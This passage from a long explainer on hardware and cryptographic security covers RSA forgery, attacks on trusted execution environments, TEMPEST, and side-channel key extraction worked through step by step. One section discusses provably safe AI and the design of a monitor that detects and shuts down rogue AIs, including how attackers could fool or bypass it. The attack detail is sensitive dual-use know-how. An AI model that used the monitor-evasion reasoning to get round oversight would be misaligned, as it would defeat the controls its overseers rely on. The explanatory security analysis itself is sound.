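By this count, attacking even a 4096-bit key would take less work than guessing an AES-128 key. The estimates are rough. They suggest that the attack on a 1024-bit key takes about 33,000 times less work than factoring, but Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) estimates that factoring takes 500,000 to a million core-years, which would reduce the ratio to about 360 to 720.

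The attack works only if the oracle performs "textbook" RSA, without the padding (extra formatting) that ordinary signatures add to a message, and answers an enormous number of queries. Privacy Pass, a protocol that Apple and Cloudflare use to let people pass a check without revealing who they are, does use RSA in a vulnerable way, but an attacker would need about 2^43 of its tokens, or nearly nine trillion. Nadia Heninger, one of the researchers, compares that to the traffic Cloudflare handles in a day. Most versions of the protocol also change their keys regularly.

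The more worrying case may be the hardware security module, a protected device that stores a key and uses it on request without ever releasing it. The researchers tested their attack on a commercial model, the Thales Luna. Even if the module never releases the key, an attacker with access to the module may still be able to forge signatures, because keeping the key inside the device does not guarantee that nobody else can sign.

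Padding soon looked less secure as well. In November 2026, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, further reduced the computation needed for forgery, though Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. According to a Russian news report, *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), padding stops helping if the attacker controls about half or more of the block to be signed. The report gives both a 1,600-fold improvement over the best known attack and a 3.5-fold saving in processor time. These figures are consistent if the first compares the method with factoring and the second with September's attack, in which case the new attack would take roughly 400 core-years.

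A different result that month concerned the replacements for RSA. Standards bodies have chosen methods based on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, because quantum computers aren't known to break them. Anthropic announced that its AI models had found a new quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, the kind that two of the main standards use. The attack is no practical threat. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, explains that the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier ones at the key sizes people use, and needs less only for far larger keys.

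Anthropic says in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) that the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while other findings raise its confidence in unstructured ones. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, told NPR in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that attempts like this by the best AI models should be encouraged, because nothing else would make people trust cryptography more. CIRG recommends combining methods that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace a broken method.

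### Provably safe systems

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want to extend proof much further. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they argue that the only way to guarantee control of an AI more capable than people is to build it so that it provably meets requirements humans have set. People can't write such proofs by hand for systems of this size, so Tegmark and Omohundro would have AI systems write them. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a short program that humans understand can check it mechanically, so nobody needs to trust the AI that found it.

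Their plan includes chips that would carry out a computation only if certain conditions provably held, for example that the chip was in a permitted place or that its permission had not expired. They see proof as the one defence that greater intelligence doesn't weaken, because even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically impossible.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols. It applies to a physical machine only insofar as the symbols describe that machine accurately, and no proof can establish that they do. He thinks the gap is manageable for a small piece of software but hopeless for requirements such as "does no harm to people", which would need detailed models of human bodies and societies, and data about their current state that nobody has. He doesn't expect AI to close the gap soon enough to help with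 near-term dangers. He also points out that anyone can check a proof on their own computer, but checking that a chip matches its description requires inspecting the chip, and inspecting it again whenever someone could have altered it.

Tegmark and Omohundro have a reasonable answer to part of this. Engineers can make useful guarantees from an imperfect model by using pessimistic bounds, as they do when they design a bridge for more traffic than it will ever carry. That works when they know roughly how wrong the model could be. It works for masking against ordinary noise, because engineers can measure the noise and add shares. But the original model left out glitches entirely, and no safety margin would have revealed them.

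Dickson's objection is strongest against guarantees about harm in the wider world. A claim such as "this chip won't run without a signed permission" is much easier to state precisely. But it holds only if the chip checks the signature correctly even when someone disturbs its voltage, and if whoever issues permissions keeps the signing key secret, so it depends on the same physical assumptions as everything else in this section.

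### Is a simple enough machine unhackable?

Some engineers think that keeping a system simple provides most of the security that a proof is supposed to guarantee. In an online debate about whether anyone could build a secure system to detect rogue AIs and shut down the computers they run on, one of them argued that a machine isn't vulnerable if the attacker controls nothing that reaches it. Many devices already come close to this. They run one small program from memory that the program can't change, they have no user accounts or browser, and other hardware discards every incoming message that isn't in the expected format and authenticated with a secret key.

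A detector of rogue AIs can't discard unexpected messages, because its job is to examine them. The engineer therefore assumes that attackers may take over the computers that read the traffic, and limits what they gain:

- Each of these computers can raise an alarm only by filling in the blanks of a fixed message, which a separate, very simple device sends.
- A central supervisor accepts nothing but those messages and has no connection to the internet.
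- Each computer also sends a signal about 100 times a second to show that it is working, so the supervisor notices if an attacker crashes it.
- A person reviews every alarm before anyone acts on it.

An attacker who captures one of the computers can then send a false alarm or withhold a real one, but can't reach the supervisor. Little Bird's engineers used much the same approach when they confined the camera software.

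The engineer assumes that guards keep attackers away from the hardware, and he dismisses side channels because attackers can't send authenticated messages without the key. That rules out attacks that require chosen messages, but an attacker may only need to listen. A device that authenticates 100 signals a second uses its key 100 times a second, at perfectly regular intervals. If an antenna could pick up its emissions with an SNR of 0.01, masking with three shares would protect the key for roughly three hours. The owners could change the key every hour or keep antennas far enough away, but simple software doesn't remove the need for such precautions.

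His opponent in the debate accepts that a really simple system isn't hackable and that a complicated one might be, but doubts that a simple one could do this job. If the detector is imprecise, it will either shut down harmless computers or miss rogue AIs. If it is precise, its makers have to keep updating it as AI changes, and each update gives an attacker a chance to corrupt the code or the people who write it. Without updates, the makers would have to get the detector right the first time, even though it would need to recognise AI systems developed later.

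## The view that security is a matter of cost

Every security proof leaves out some attacks, and someone has to decide which of those are worth defending against. People who hold the cost view decide by asking what each attack would cost and who would pay for it. Safe makers have long taken a similar approach, rating a safe by how many minutes it resists a burglar with good tools rather than expecting it to resist forever.

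### When an attack is worth making

An attack is worth making when

*V* × *p* > *C*,

where *V* is what the secret is worth to the attacker, *p* is the chance of success and *C* is the cost of the attack. Suppose the secret is worth $100,000 and the equipment costs $170,000, a price that researchers once cited for tapping a server's memory. Even an attacker who was certain to succeed would lose $70,000. If the equipment costs $1,000, the attack pays whenever the chance of success is above 1 per cent.

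Equipment is only part of the cost. Suppose the thief is an employee who sees a 5 per cent chance of being caught, at a cost of $500,000 in lost earnings and legal bills. That adds $25,000 to the expected cost, so with the $1,000 equipment the chance of success now has to exceed 26 per cent for the theft to be worthwhile. A camera in the server room may therefore deter this thief more than a large rise in the price of the equipment.

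An attacker can also spread the cost over several thefts. Two secrets worth $100,000 each would pay for the $170,000 equipment and leave $30,000. In *Side Channels*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, Anderson writes that once an attacker has studied one type of bank card and built a doctored payment terminal, each further card costs almost nothing to break. Sometimes a single secret gives access to many machines. In 2016, researchers extracted the key that Philips Hue lamps used to check software updates. Millions of lamps held the same key, so extracting it from one was enough to write a worm that could spread from lamp to lamp.

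The best argument for the cost view is that attackers choose among methods. A thief who can trick an employee into giving up a password for $5,000 has no reason to spend $170,000 on tapping memory. Raising the price of tapping to $1 million then achieves nothing, because the thief was never going to pay for it. The cost view can therefore explain why most leaks do no harm, even if every computer leaks. Defenders can also use it to decide where to spend the next dollar, which they can't do with a list of a proof's assumptions. RAND, a US research organisation, similarly grades the security of AI companies by the resources of the attackers they could stop.

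### TEMPEST

Western governments learned the cost of defending against leaks through a problem that the US government code-named TEMPEST. During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy enciphered teletype messages by mixing them with single-use random tapes, a method that no mathematical attack can break. Bell supplied the mixing device. According to *TEMPEST*, a history that the US National Security Agency later declassified, a Bell researcher noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the device stepped, and found that he could read the message from the spikes.

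The Signal Corps, the army's communications branch, doubted that anyone could exploit such tiny signals in the field. Bell's engineers therefore set up in a New York building across the street from one of the Corps's cipher centres, about 80 feet away. They recorded the signals for an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75 per cent of the text.

Bell then built a mixer with shielding and filters. It had trouble getting rid of heat, was hard to maintain, and would have required the army to send its existing machines back for rebuilding. The Signal Corps rejected it and instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across. That zone would reach only about 50 feet from its centre, so it wouldn't have stopped Bell's engineers.

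After the war the problem was largely forgotten until 1951, when the CIA rediscovered it by reading messages a quarter of a mile down the signal line. New rules required American signals intelligence units to control the area within 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teletypes at once to confuse eavesdroppers, or get a waiver. By the NSA's own account, the 200-foot figure was arbitrary, chosen because it was the largest zone officials thought most stations could maintain.

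From the 1960s, NATO governments spent billions of dollars a year on shielded equipment. Anderson writes that after the Cold War people began to realise that "there had usually been nobody listening". When military budgets fell, governments turned to a cheaper system that sorts equipment by how far away an eavesdropper can pick up its emissions. Zone 1 equipment should be safe from an eavesdropper 20 metres away, Zone 2 from 120 metres and Zone 3 from 1,200 metres. Ordinary commercial computers usually fall in Zone 2. An organisation can put its most sensitive data on the machines farthest from its fence and buy shielding only for machines that are too close to it.

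Eavesdroppers did listen in a few places. In 1962, an American officer in Japan was routinely inspecting the area around his cipher centre when he found an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital carport, perhaps a hundred feet away. It had vanished by the next day. One television antenna on the hospital roof pointed at the cipher centre, while the others pointed towards Tokyo. Nobody established what, if anything, the listeners had recovered. Shielding may also have discouraged eavesdroppers elsewhere, so their absence doesn't prove that all the money spent on it was wasted.

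Documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the NSA give better evidence for the cost view. According to Anderson, they show that the main American target for this kind of eavesdropping was the diplomatic missions to the United Nations in New York, and that even there the agency used it only against the handful of countries whose computers it couldn't infect with malware. So even an agency with a huge budget and expert staff used malware, the cheaper method, when it could.

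### What criminals and spies have done

The clearest criminal use of side channels involves pay television. By the early 1990s, pirates seem to have known that measuring the current a subscriber's smart card drew could reveal information about the card. Paul Kocher and colleagues published a powerful version of the method in 1998. The cost rule explains why pirates might have found the method first. A pirate could take out a subscription, study the card at home with no guards to avoid, and sell what he learned to many customers.

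Other known cases are rarer than the research might suggest. Anderson cites a 2019 study of 88,000 Android apps by Joel Reardon and colleagues. More than 12,000 of the apps had the means to exploit side channels or hidden communication paths, but only 61 did so, or about one in 200. The computer scientist Chetan Jaiswal, in Internet Retailing's *A side‑channel attack*, writes that most criminals rely on cheaper methods such as phishing, stolen passwords and ransomware. He notes that Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches highlights software vulnerabilities and ransomware, and doesn't present side channels as a routine method of attack.

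Side channels have still been expensive. Anderson counts three incidents that cost billions: the shielding programmes, a delay of two or three years in issuing smart cards after Kocher's discovery, and the redesign of processors after Spectre and a related attack, Meltdown. In all three cases he attributes the costs to defence and delay, not to theft.

Breach statistics probably undercount side-channel attacks, though nobody knows by how much. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, but someone who records a computer's emissions leaves no trace in its logs, and the computer accepts the stolen key as valid when the thief later uses it. Investigators may conclude that someone stole a password or bribed an employee. A spy agency's success can stay hidden for decades. In 1960, British intelligence found that the enciphered traffic from the French embassy in London carried a faint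 copy of the original text, and built equipment to recover it. The public learned of this 27 years later, from a former officer's memoirs.

The missing cases make the statistics less reliable for espionage than for crime. Criminals have to turn secrets into money, and a wave of unexplained thefts from well-protected systems would probably attract attention. A government that reads another's messages may never do anything that reveals the spying. So the record supports the claim that ordinary companies face greater dangers than side channels, but it provides little evidence about the risk to a target that a major intelligence agency badly wants.

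### Why Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks

Chip makers apply the cost view when they decide which attacks a TEE should resist. AMD's 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP, its TEE for virtual machines, covers a thief who removes memory chips and analyses them elsewhere, but excludes attacks on the memory connection while the machine is running. AMD's reason is that these attacks "are very complex and require a significant level of local access and resources".

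In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three such attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, all of which use an interposer. AMD responded to Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Both times it said it planned no mitigations and pointed to the table of threats in the 2020 paper.

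TEE.fail doesn't fit that table exactly. The table's two physical threats are analyzing memory chips after removing them and actively corrupting memory, whereas TEE.fail reads the traffic without altering it. But AMD's customers had other warnings. *SEV-SNP Overview*, a set of AMD slides by Singh from 2021, lists attacks on the data connections of a running system among those that the technology doesn't stop. In later guidance for programmers, AMD warned that someone monitoring the memory connection might be able to deduce data from the ciphertext.

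Intel took the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM, which broke its SGX technology. It said its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel traces this limit to *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, a 2021 paper by its engineers Johnson, Makaram and colleagues. It declined to list the attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws, and advised customers to find out how well a machine's owner protects it physically. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said the third attack didn't change its position.

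There are good reasons for excluding physical attacks. A cloud server runs software from many strangers, any of whom might attack from anywhere in the world, while only a few people can open the machine. Protecting customers from the strangers is useful even if those few people remain a danger. Rob Stubbs, a commenter on Schneier's blog, adds that a processor can hardly protect a whole computer against physical attack, and that doing so would need tamper-resistant hardware like that in hardware security modules.

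Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against" ("enclave" is another name for a TEE). AMD and Intel had published their exclusion of physical access years earlier, so his objection, like ANSSI's criticism, is about what customers need. AMD's white paper acknowledges that customers may want to protect their work from the cloud administrator.

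Some sellers have promised more than the chip makers did. *Threat Model*, a customer guide from the cloud company enclaive, says that SGX is designed to protect against attackers who can probe the connections to memory. That claim was more accurate for the original SGX on personal computers, which encrypted much less memory, but more strongly.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes customers for whom the exclusion removes most of the benefit of TEEs. Many blockchain networks let any computer join, wherever it is, if its chip provides a valid attestation. They use TEEs so that members don't have to trust whoever runs each computer. One of these systems, BuilderNet, processes millions of dollars a month in transactions on Ethereum, a large blockchain. The paper shows how a dishonest operator could read BuilderNet's secrets and profit by trading ahead of its users without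 being detected.

This attacker pays nothing for the "local access" in AMD's argument, because the computer is in the attacker's own building. There are no guards, and the chance of punishment is close to zero. That leaves the price of the equipment and the operator's own time. AMD's cost estimate may have been reasonable for an outsider, but these customers worry about insiders.

After the researchers disclosed the attack, several of these networks began checking that a chip is in a known cloud company's data centre. This check makes physical access expensive again, but it requires trusting the cloud company, and the TEE was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

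### When cost estimates collapse

The figure of $170,000 came from earlier research, and defenders of TEEs had argued that physical attacks required a controlled laboratory and expensive equipment. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 in total on their interposer and second-hand instruments, and The Hacker News' *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX* (2025) puts the cost of the equipment for Battering RAM at under $50. At $50, an attack on the $100,000 secret pays if its chance of success is above one in 2,000.

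These prices leave out the researchers' own labour, which must have cost far more than $1,000. But later attackers don't have to repeat all of that work, because the TEE.fail researchers published the plans for their interposer, according to SecurityWeek.

The collapse shows a weakness in how people use cost estimates. The $170,000 was the price of one method, so it set only an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack. A defender needs to know the minimum an attack would cost. To establish that minimum, the defender must rule out every cheaper method, including those nobody has thought of, which is as hard as the proofs that the cost view was supposed to make unnecessary. Bernstein's advice to make every attack cost more than *C* has the same difficulty.

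Mistakes of this kind last longer when they are built into hardware. A company that underestimates phishing can retrain its staff within weeks. But according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change the way its current processors encrypt memory, so a design based on a judgement about prices remains in those processors while the prices keep falling.

A defender can allow for falling attack costs with a safety margin. The fall from $170,000 to $1,000 was a factor of 170. To remain secure after another fall of that size, a machine holding a $100,000 secret would need to resist attacks that now cost up to $17 million, which is a high standard for an ordinary server.

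Reducing the value of each attack may be easier. An owner can change keys often, or divide valuable data among machines so that breaking one of them yields little. Secret Network, a blockchain with a market value of about $57 million, instead used one master key on all the computers that validated its transactions, so Chuang and colleagues needed to break only one of them to read the whole network's confidential data.

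## Can a key be recovered from power use and emissions?

The effort needed to recover a key from power use or emissions depends largely on how many traces the attacker has to collect. An attacker can usually learn very little about the key from a single trace, because the part of the signal that depends on the key is much smaller than the noise. Averaging many traces reduces the noise but preserves that part of the signal, so an attacker who can keep measuring a device while it uses the same key can often recover the whole key.

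### Timing attacks

*Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed how to recover a key from timing alone. RSA decryption and Diffie-Hellman, a method for two parties to agree on a key, both compute *y*^*x* mod *n*, the remainder when *y*^*x* is divided by *n*. The attacker can see *y*, and *x* is the secret. A simple program works through *x* one bit at a time. If the bit is 1, it multiplies a running value by *y*. In either case, it then squares the value and moves on to the next bit.

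Kocher learned more from the total running time than the approximate number of ones in *x*, because each multiplication takes a slightly different time depending on the numbers involved. Suppose the attacker already knows the first ten bits. For every recorded message, he can repeat the victim's calculation up to that point and work out how long the next multiplication would take if the eleventh bit were 1. If the messages that would make this multiplication slow also tend to have long total times, the bit is probably 1; otherwise, it is probably 0. He can then use the same timings to find the twelfth bit, and so on to the end.

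The attacker subtracts the predicted time from each total and checks how much the remainders vary. The total is *T* = *e* + *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*_w, where *t*ᵢ is the time spent on bit *i* and *e* is measurement error. Subtracting a correct *t*ᵢ removes a source of variation, while subtracting the time of a step that never happened adds one. A wrong guess also spoils every later prediction, so the attacker soon notices and can go back and correct it.

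Kocher tested the method on a 120 MHz Pentium computer, using a Diffie-Hellman calculation with a 256-bit secret. The whole calculation took about 0.42 seconds and typically varied by 235 millionths of a second, while a single multiplication varied by only 12 millionths. With 250 timings, he could tell a correct step from an incorrect one more than 85 per cent of the time, about as often as his theory predicted.

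His attacks on the faster methods that RSA software often uses were still theoretical. Such software starts by dividing the message by a secret prime *p*. In the code he measured, this took an average of 42 millionths of a second if the message was smaller than *p* and 74 if it was larger. An attacker who can choose messages could therefore use the timings to judge whether each one was above or below *p*, and gradually narrow down its value.

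Kocher also warned that always doing the extra multiplication isn't enough, because the time taken by the squarings depends on the data too. He preferred blinding, in which the device multiplies the message by a secret random number before the calculation and corrects the result afterwards. The attacker then doesn't know which numbers the device is working on, so they can't predict how long any step will take.

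### Why power use depends on data

Timing a calculation gives the attacker one number, but a trace of the device's power use during that calculation can contain thousands, each showing how much current the device drew at one moment.

A chip represents a 1 by charging a wire and a 0 by discharging it, using pairs of transistors that connect the wire to either the power supply or ground. Charging a wire of capacitance *C* to a voltage *V* takes about *CV*² of energy from the supply, while a wire that keeps its value takes almost none. A step that charges eight wires therefore draws more energy than a step that charges one, so power measurements contain information about both the operations and the data (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011, *Introduction to differential power analysis*).

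An attacker can work from a simple model of the chip. Brkić's *Power Analysis Attacks 101* describes two. The Hamming distance is the number of bits that change, so going from 1010 to 1110 has a distance of 1. The Hamming weight is the number of ones in a value, so 00110011 has a weight of 4. Real chips follow these models only loosely, but that is enough when the attacker has many traces.

An attacker can extract secrets from some devices using a single power trace. For example, if squarings and multiplications look different on an oscilloscope, the attacker can read an RSA key off the screen. Constant-time code prevents that. *Differential Power Analysis*, published by Kocher, Jaffe and Jun in the late 1990s, describes a method that works even when the order of operations never changes, because it measures how the data affects power use.

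### Guessing one byte of an AES key

AES begins by combining each byte of the message with a byte of the key by exclusive-or. It then replaces the result with another byte from a fixed public table called the S-box. If the message byte is *p* and the key byte is *k*, the device handles the value *S*(*p* ⊕ *k*). The attacker knows *p* and the table, so for any guess at *k* they can predict that value and its Hamming weight.

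Suppose the true key byte is 3 and the attacker has four traces. The power readings in this example are invented, but the predictions come from the real AES table:

| Message byte | Ones predicted if *k* = 3 | Ones predicted if *k* = 0 | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 56 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 33 |
| 15 | 7 | 5 | 58 |
| 11 | 2 | 4 | 34 |

The predictions for *k* = 3 rise and fall with the measured power, and those for *k* = 0 don't. The usual measure of this agreement is Pearson's correlation,

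*r* = Σ(*h* − *h̄*)(*m* − *m̄*) / √(Σ(*h* − *h̄*)² × Σ(*m* − *m̄*)²),

where *h* is the predicted number of ones, *m* is the measured power, and a bar means the average. It is 1 when the two move together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Here it comes to 0.99 for *k* = 3 and 0.02 for *k* = 0. The attacker does the same for all 256 guesses and keeps the one with the highest correlation. The original version of the method was cruder. It predicted a single bit, sorted the traces into predicted ones and predicted zeros, and compared the averages of the two groups.

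The S-box, which makes AES strong mathematically, also helps the attacker. If the device only computed *p* ⊕ *k*, a guess with one wrong bit would still have three quarters of the right guess's correlation with the power use. The S-box scrambles its input so thoroughly that a guess with one wrong bit usually predicts the power use little better than any other wrong guess, so the right one stands out.

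The attacker usually doesn't know when the device handles the byte, so he calculates the correlation at every point in the trace and looks for a peak. He can use the same traces for all sixteen bytes of the key, so he has only 4,096 guesses to test.

### How many traces it takes

With real noise, four traces would be useless. In a set of *N* traces, a wrong guess doesn't get a correlation of exactly 0. Chance moves it up or down by about 1/√*N*, and chance moves the right guess's correlation by about as much. The gap between the two therefore has a typical error of √(2/*N*). If the true correlation is *ρ*, the right guess beats a given wrong one 99.99 per cent of the time when *ρ* is 3.72 times that error. Solving for *N* gives

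*N* = 2 × 3.72² / *ρ*² ≈ 28 / *ρ*².

| True correlation | Traces needed | Time at 1,000 traces a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,800 | 3 seconds |
| 0.01 | 280,000 | 5 minutes |
| 0.001 | 28,000,000 | 8 hours |

A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.01. At that ratio, the rough formula for masking gives 100 traces for an unmasked device, which is only enough to begin detecting the secret. Determining it with confidence takes 28 times as many, or about 2,800 traces.

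Even 2,800 traces don't guarantee recovery of the whole key. Each of the sixteen bytes has one right value and 255 wrong ones, so there are 4,080 wrong values in all, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of scoring above the right one. At least one byte could therefore come out wrong in up to 40 per cent of attacks. The attacker can largely overcome this by keeping the best four guesses for each byte and trying all 4^16 combinations, about four billion, which a computer can search quickly.

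The formula assumes that Hamming weight describes the leak well, that the traces line up in time, and that the device isn't masked. When one of these assumptions fails, the correlation is lower and the attack needs more traces. The formula has no minimum correlation below which the attack stops working, so a faint leak protects a key only if the attacker can't collect enough traces.

### Keys from ordinary computers

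Small devices such as smart cards suit this method because the attacker can hold them and the chip does one thing at a time. A laptop is harder to attack because its processor runs billions of cycles a second and handles many tasks at once, while a microphone picks up only frequencies tens of thousands of times lower. Genkin and colleagues overcame this by making the signal larger instead of averaging away the noise.

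The attack targeted GnuPG, a free encryption program whose RSA decryption uses a secret prime *q*. The researchers recovered *q* one bit at a time by sending messages constructed so that the next bit determined whether the program worked with a number full of zeros or one that looked random. GnuPG saved time by skipping multiplications by blocks of zeros. It checked for such blocks about 129,000 times in a single decryption with a 4,096-bit key, so one bit of *q* changed what the processor was doing for the whole decryption. The change lasted a large fraction of a second, which is slow enough to hear.

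The other channels carry finer detail, so they needed less amplification and far fewer messages:

| Channel | Where the attacker measured | Time to recover an RSA key |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10 metres away with a parabolic microphone, or 30 centimetres with a phone | About an hour |
| Electric potential | A hand on the laptop's metal parts, or the far end of a 10-metre cable | A few seconds |
| Radio | Half a metre away with a loop of wire and a cheap receiver | A few seconds |

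The attacker has to get the laptop to decrypt chosen messages. Some email programs passed incoming encrypted messages to GnuPG automatically, so the attacker only had to send an email. Other software running on the laptop did not necessarily hide the signal. When it ran on another processor core and its workload stayed about the same, it only shifted the signal to a different frequency.

GnuPG's developers responded with a form of blinding, which stops the attack because the program no longer works on the number the attacker chose. Genkin and colleagues caution that such defences need careful design for each encryption method and channel, and often slow the program considerably.

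The researchers who filmed a card reader's power light in 2023 faced a similar mismatch in speed. A video camera takes perhaps 60 frames a second, far too few to follow a calculation. But many cameras read each frame line by line, so if the light fills the picture, every line is a separate reading of its brightness. That gives tens of thousands of readings a second, enough to see when the card starts and finishes each signature. Small differences in how long the signatures took then revealed the key, so this was in effect a timing attack. Collecting enough signatures took 65 minutes of filming.

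*SleepWalk* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025) simplified the measurement further. The researchers connected an oscilloscope to the power pins of a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, and used only one number from each trace, the height of a brief spike in power. The spike occurs when a program asks the operating system to let it sleep, and the processor saves the program's data and switches to another task. Its height depends on the data being saved and on what the processor was doing beforehand. The researchers attribute the second effect to heat, because busier circuits get warmer and warm transistors waste more current. Because the spike is easy to find, the attacker doesn't need to align the traces or know when the encryption ran.

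The researchers used the spike to recover a full key for SIKE, an encryption method that cryptographers have since abandoned for unrelated reasons. The SIKE program was constant-time code, but the researchers sent it messages that turned much of the calculation into zeros whenever two neighbouring key bits differed. For AES-128, they recovered ten of the sixteen key bytes. A single processor testing one key every five nanoseconds could try the remaining 2^48 possibilities in about 16 days.

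The measurements took more effort than the paper's phrase "a single power trace point" might suggest. For AES, the computer encrypted the same message 150,000 times before each spike, and the researchers averaged 5,000 spikes at a time. Each average therefore took 750 million encryptions and about three hours. In a preliminary test, setting four bytes to zero changed the spike by less than 0.4 millivolts on a 5-volt supply.

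To choose messages for the AES attack, the attacker must also already be able to have ciphertexts decrypted with the target key. Sanjaya and colleagues acknowledge that other power attacks recover AES keys more successfully. Their result matters more as a warning that a secret can affect the power supply even after the calculation has finished.

### EUCLEAK, an attack on a certified chip

Security chips, unlike these computers, are designed to resist someone with a probe, and manufacturers pay independent laboratories to test them. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab still extracted a signing key from an Infineon chip used in the YubiKey 5, a small token that proves its owner's identity when they log in to a website.

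The chip signs with ECDSA, a common signature method, which needs a new secret random number *k*, called a nonce, for every signature. A signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, with

*s* = (*h* + *x* × *r*) / *k* mod *n*,

where *h* is a fingerprint of the message, *x* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. Everyone can see *r*, *s* and *h*. Anyone who learns *k* for even one signature can therefore calculate the private key as *x* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r* mod *n*.

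To divide by *k*, the chip used a version of Euclid's algorithm, which works by repeated division, and the time its steps took depended on the number being processed. Infineon had added blinding, so the chip first multiplied *k* by a random number, but Roche reports in *EUCLEAK* that this random number had only 32 bits. An attacker could work out the blinded nonce from the timing of the steps, which was visible in the chip's radio emissions, then try all 4.3 billion possible random numbers, calculate a private key from each, and check it against the public key. If the random number had been as long as the nonce, the blinded value would have revealed nothing about *k*.

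For 14 years, about 80 evaluations at the highest certification levels failed to find this flaw. Infineon has fixed its software, and YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later don't have the flaw, but owners can't update the firmware on older keys.

Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, describes the attack's development as a two-year project with many dead ends. His own team at the security company NCC Group then tried to repeat the attack in two weeks. They made a probe from a loop of wire half a millimetre across, supported by a copper tube from a discarded heating part. They captured the signal that leaks the nonce but ran out of time before recovering a key. Their work shows that copying the measurement takes much less time than inventing it, but signal fidelity and analysis remained obstacles to a working attack.

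NinjaLab advises people to keep using the affected tokens because the attack requires physical access, expensive equipment and technical skill, and the tokens protect against phishing, which is far more common. That is sound advice for almost everyone. Infineon's chips are also in electronic passports and cryptocurrency wallets, but NinjaLab hadn't checked whether the attack works on those.

### Testing a product for leakage

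Trying every known attack on a product would take too long, so laboratories often use a simpler test that asks whether the traces depend on the data at all. The tester records one set of traces while the device encrypts the same message over and over, and another while it encrypts random messages. If nothing leaks, the two sets should have the same average power at every moment. To compare them, the tester calculates

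*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*N*₁ + *s*₂²/*N*₂),

where *m* is a set's average at that moment, *s* is its standard deviation (a measure of how much the readings vary) and *N* is the number of traces. A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. Chance alone produces one at only about seven moments in a million.

*Side-Channel Leakage Assessment of an FPGA-Based AES-256 Implementation Using TVLA* (Waszkiewicz, 2026) applied this test to AES-256 on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure. With 20,000 traces per configuration, the study found 84 leaking points in the power use and 10 in the radio emissions, so the design failed the test. Compared with AES-128, the longer key only doubles the number of guesses, to 8,192.

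Failing the test doesn't prove that anyone can extract the key. For example, the device may leak the message while loading it, and the attacker often knows the message already. Waszkiewicz's result shows that the design needs countermeasures, but not how many traces an attack would take.

A pass means only that the tester found no leak with a particular number of traces and particular equipment. More traces could reveal a leak, because *t* grows with the square root of the number of traces. Suppose a leak is so faint that 20,000 traces give an average *t* of 1, and the product passes easily. With 405,000 traces, the same leak would give an average *t* of 4.5, and an attacker who records 1,000 traces a second would have that many in under seven minutes.

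The basic test also checks only one moment at a time. A masked device may handle the shares of a secret at different moments, and an attacker who combines those moments can find a leak that the test misses. Testers can check combinations too, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the trace's length. The result also depends on which operations and inputs the testers choose. The flaw in Infineon's chip was in one step of making a signature, so a perfect result for the chip's AES circuit would not have revealed it.

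### Shielding, noise and key changes

Shielding reduces the signal that reaches the attacker. As long as the noise is larger than the signal, the correlation falls in proportion to the signal, so the number of traces needed rises with the inverse square of the signal. Cutting the signal to a tenth multiplies the traces needed by 100, from 2,800 to 280,000 in the example above. At 1,000 traces a second, recording would take about five minutes instead of three seconds, which would deter few attackers. Cutting the signal to a thousandth would require 2.8 billion traces, or about a month of recording.

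Each type of shielding protects against only some side channels. Genkin and colleagues list metal enclosures against radio, sound-absorbing enclosures against microphones, insulation against touch, and fibre-optic connections instead of metal cables. They describe these measures as expensive and cumbersome, and governments found the same with TEMPEST.

The same square law applies when a defender adds noise. In Kocher's example, an attacker needs 1,000 timings to break a device whose running time varies by 10 milliseconds, and ten million if the defender adds random delays that vary by a second. These delays slow the device, because they have to average several seconds to vary that much. Kocher points out that cryptographers wouldn't normally accept a system that takes only ten million steps to break.

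Delays can also work by shifting the sensitive operation to a different moment in each trace. If it is equally likely to fall at any of ten moments, the correlation at each drops to a tenth, so the attacker needs 100 times as many traces. But an attacker who adds up the readings from all ten moments needs only about ten times as many, and one who can realign the traces may need hardly more than without the delays.

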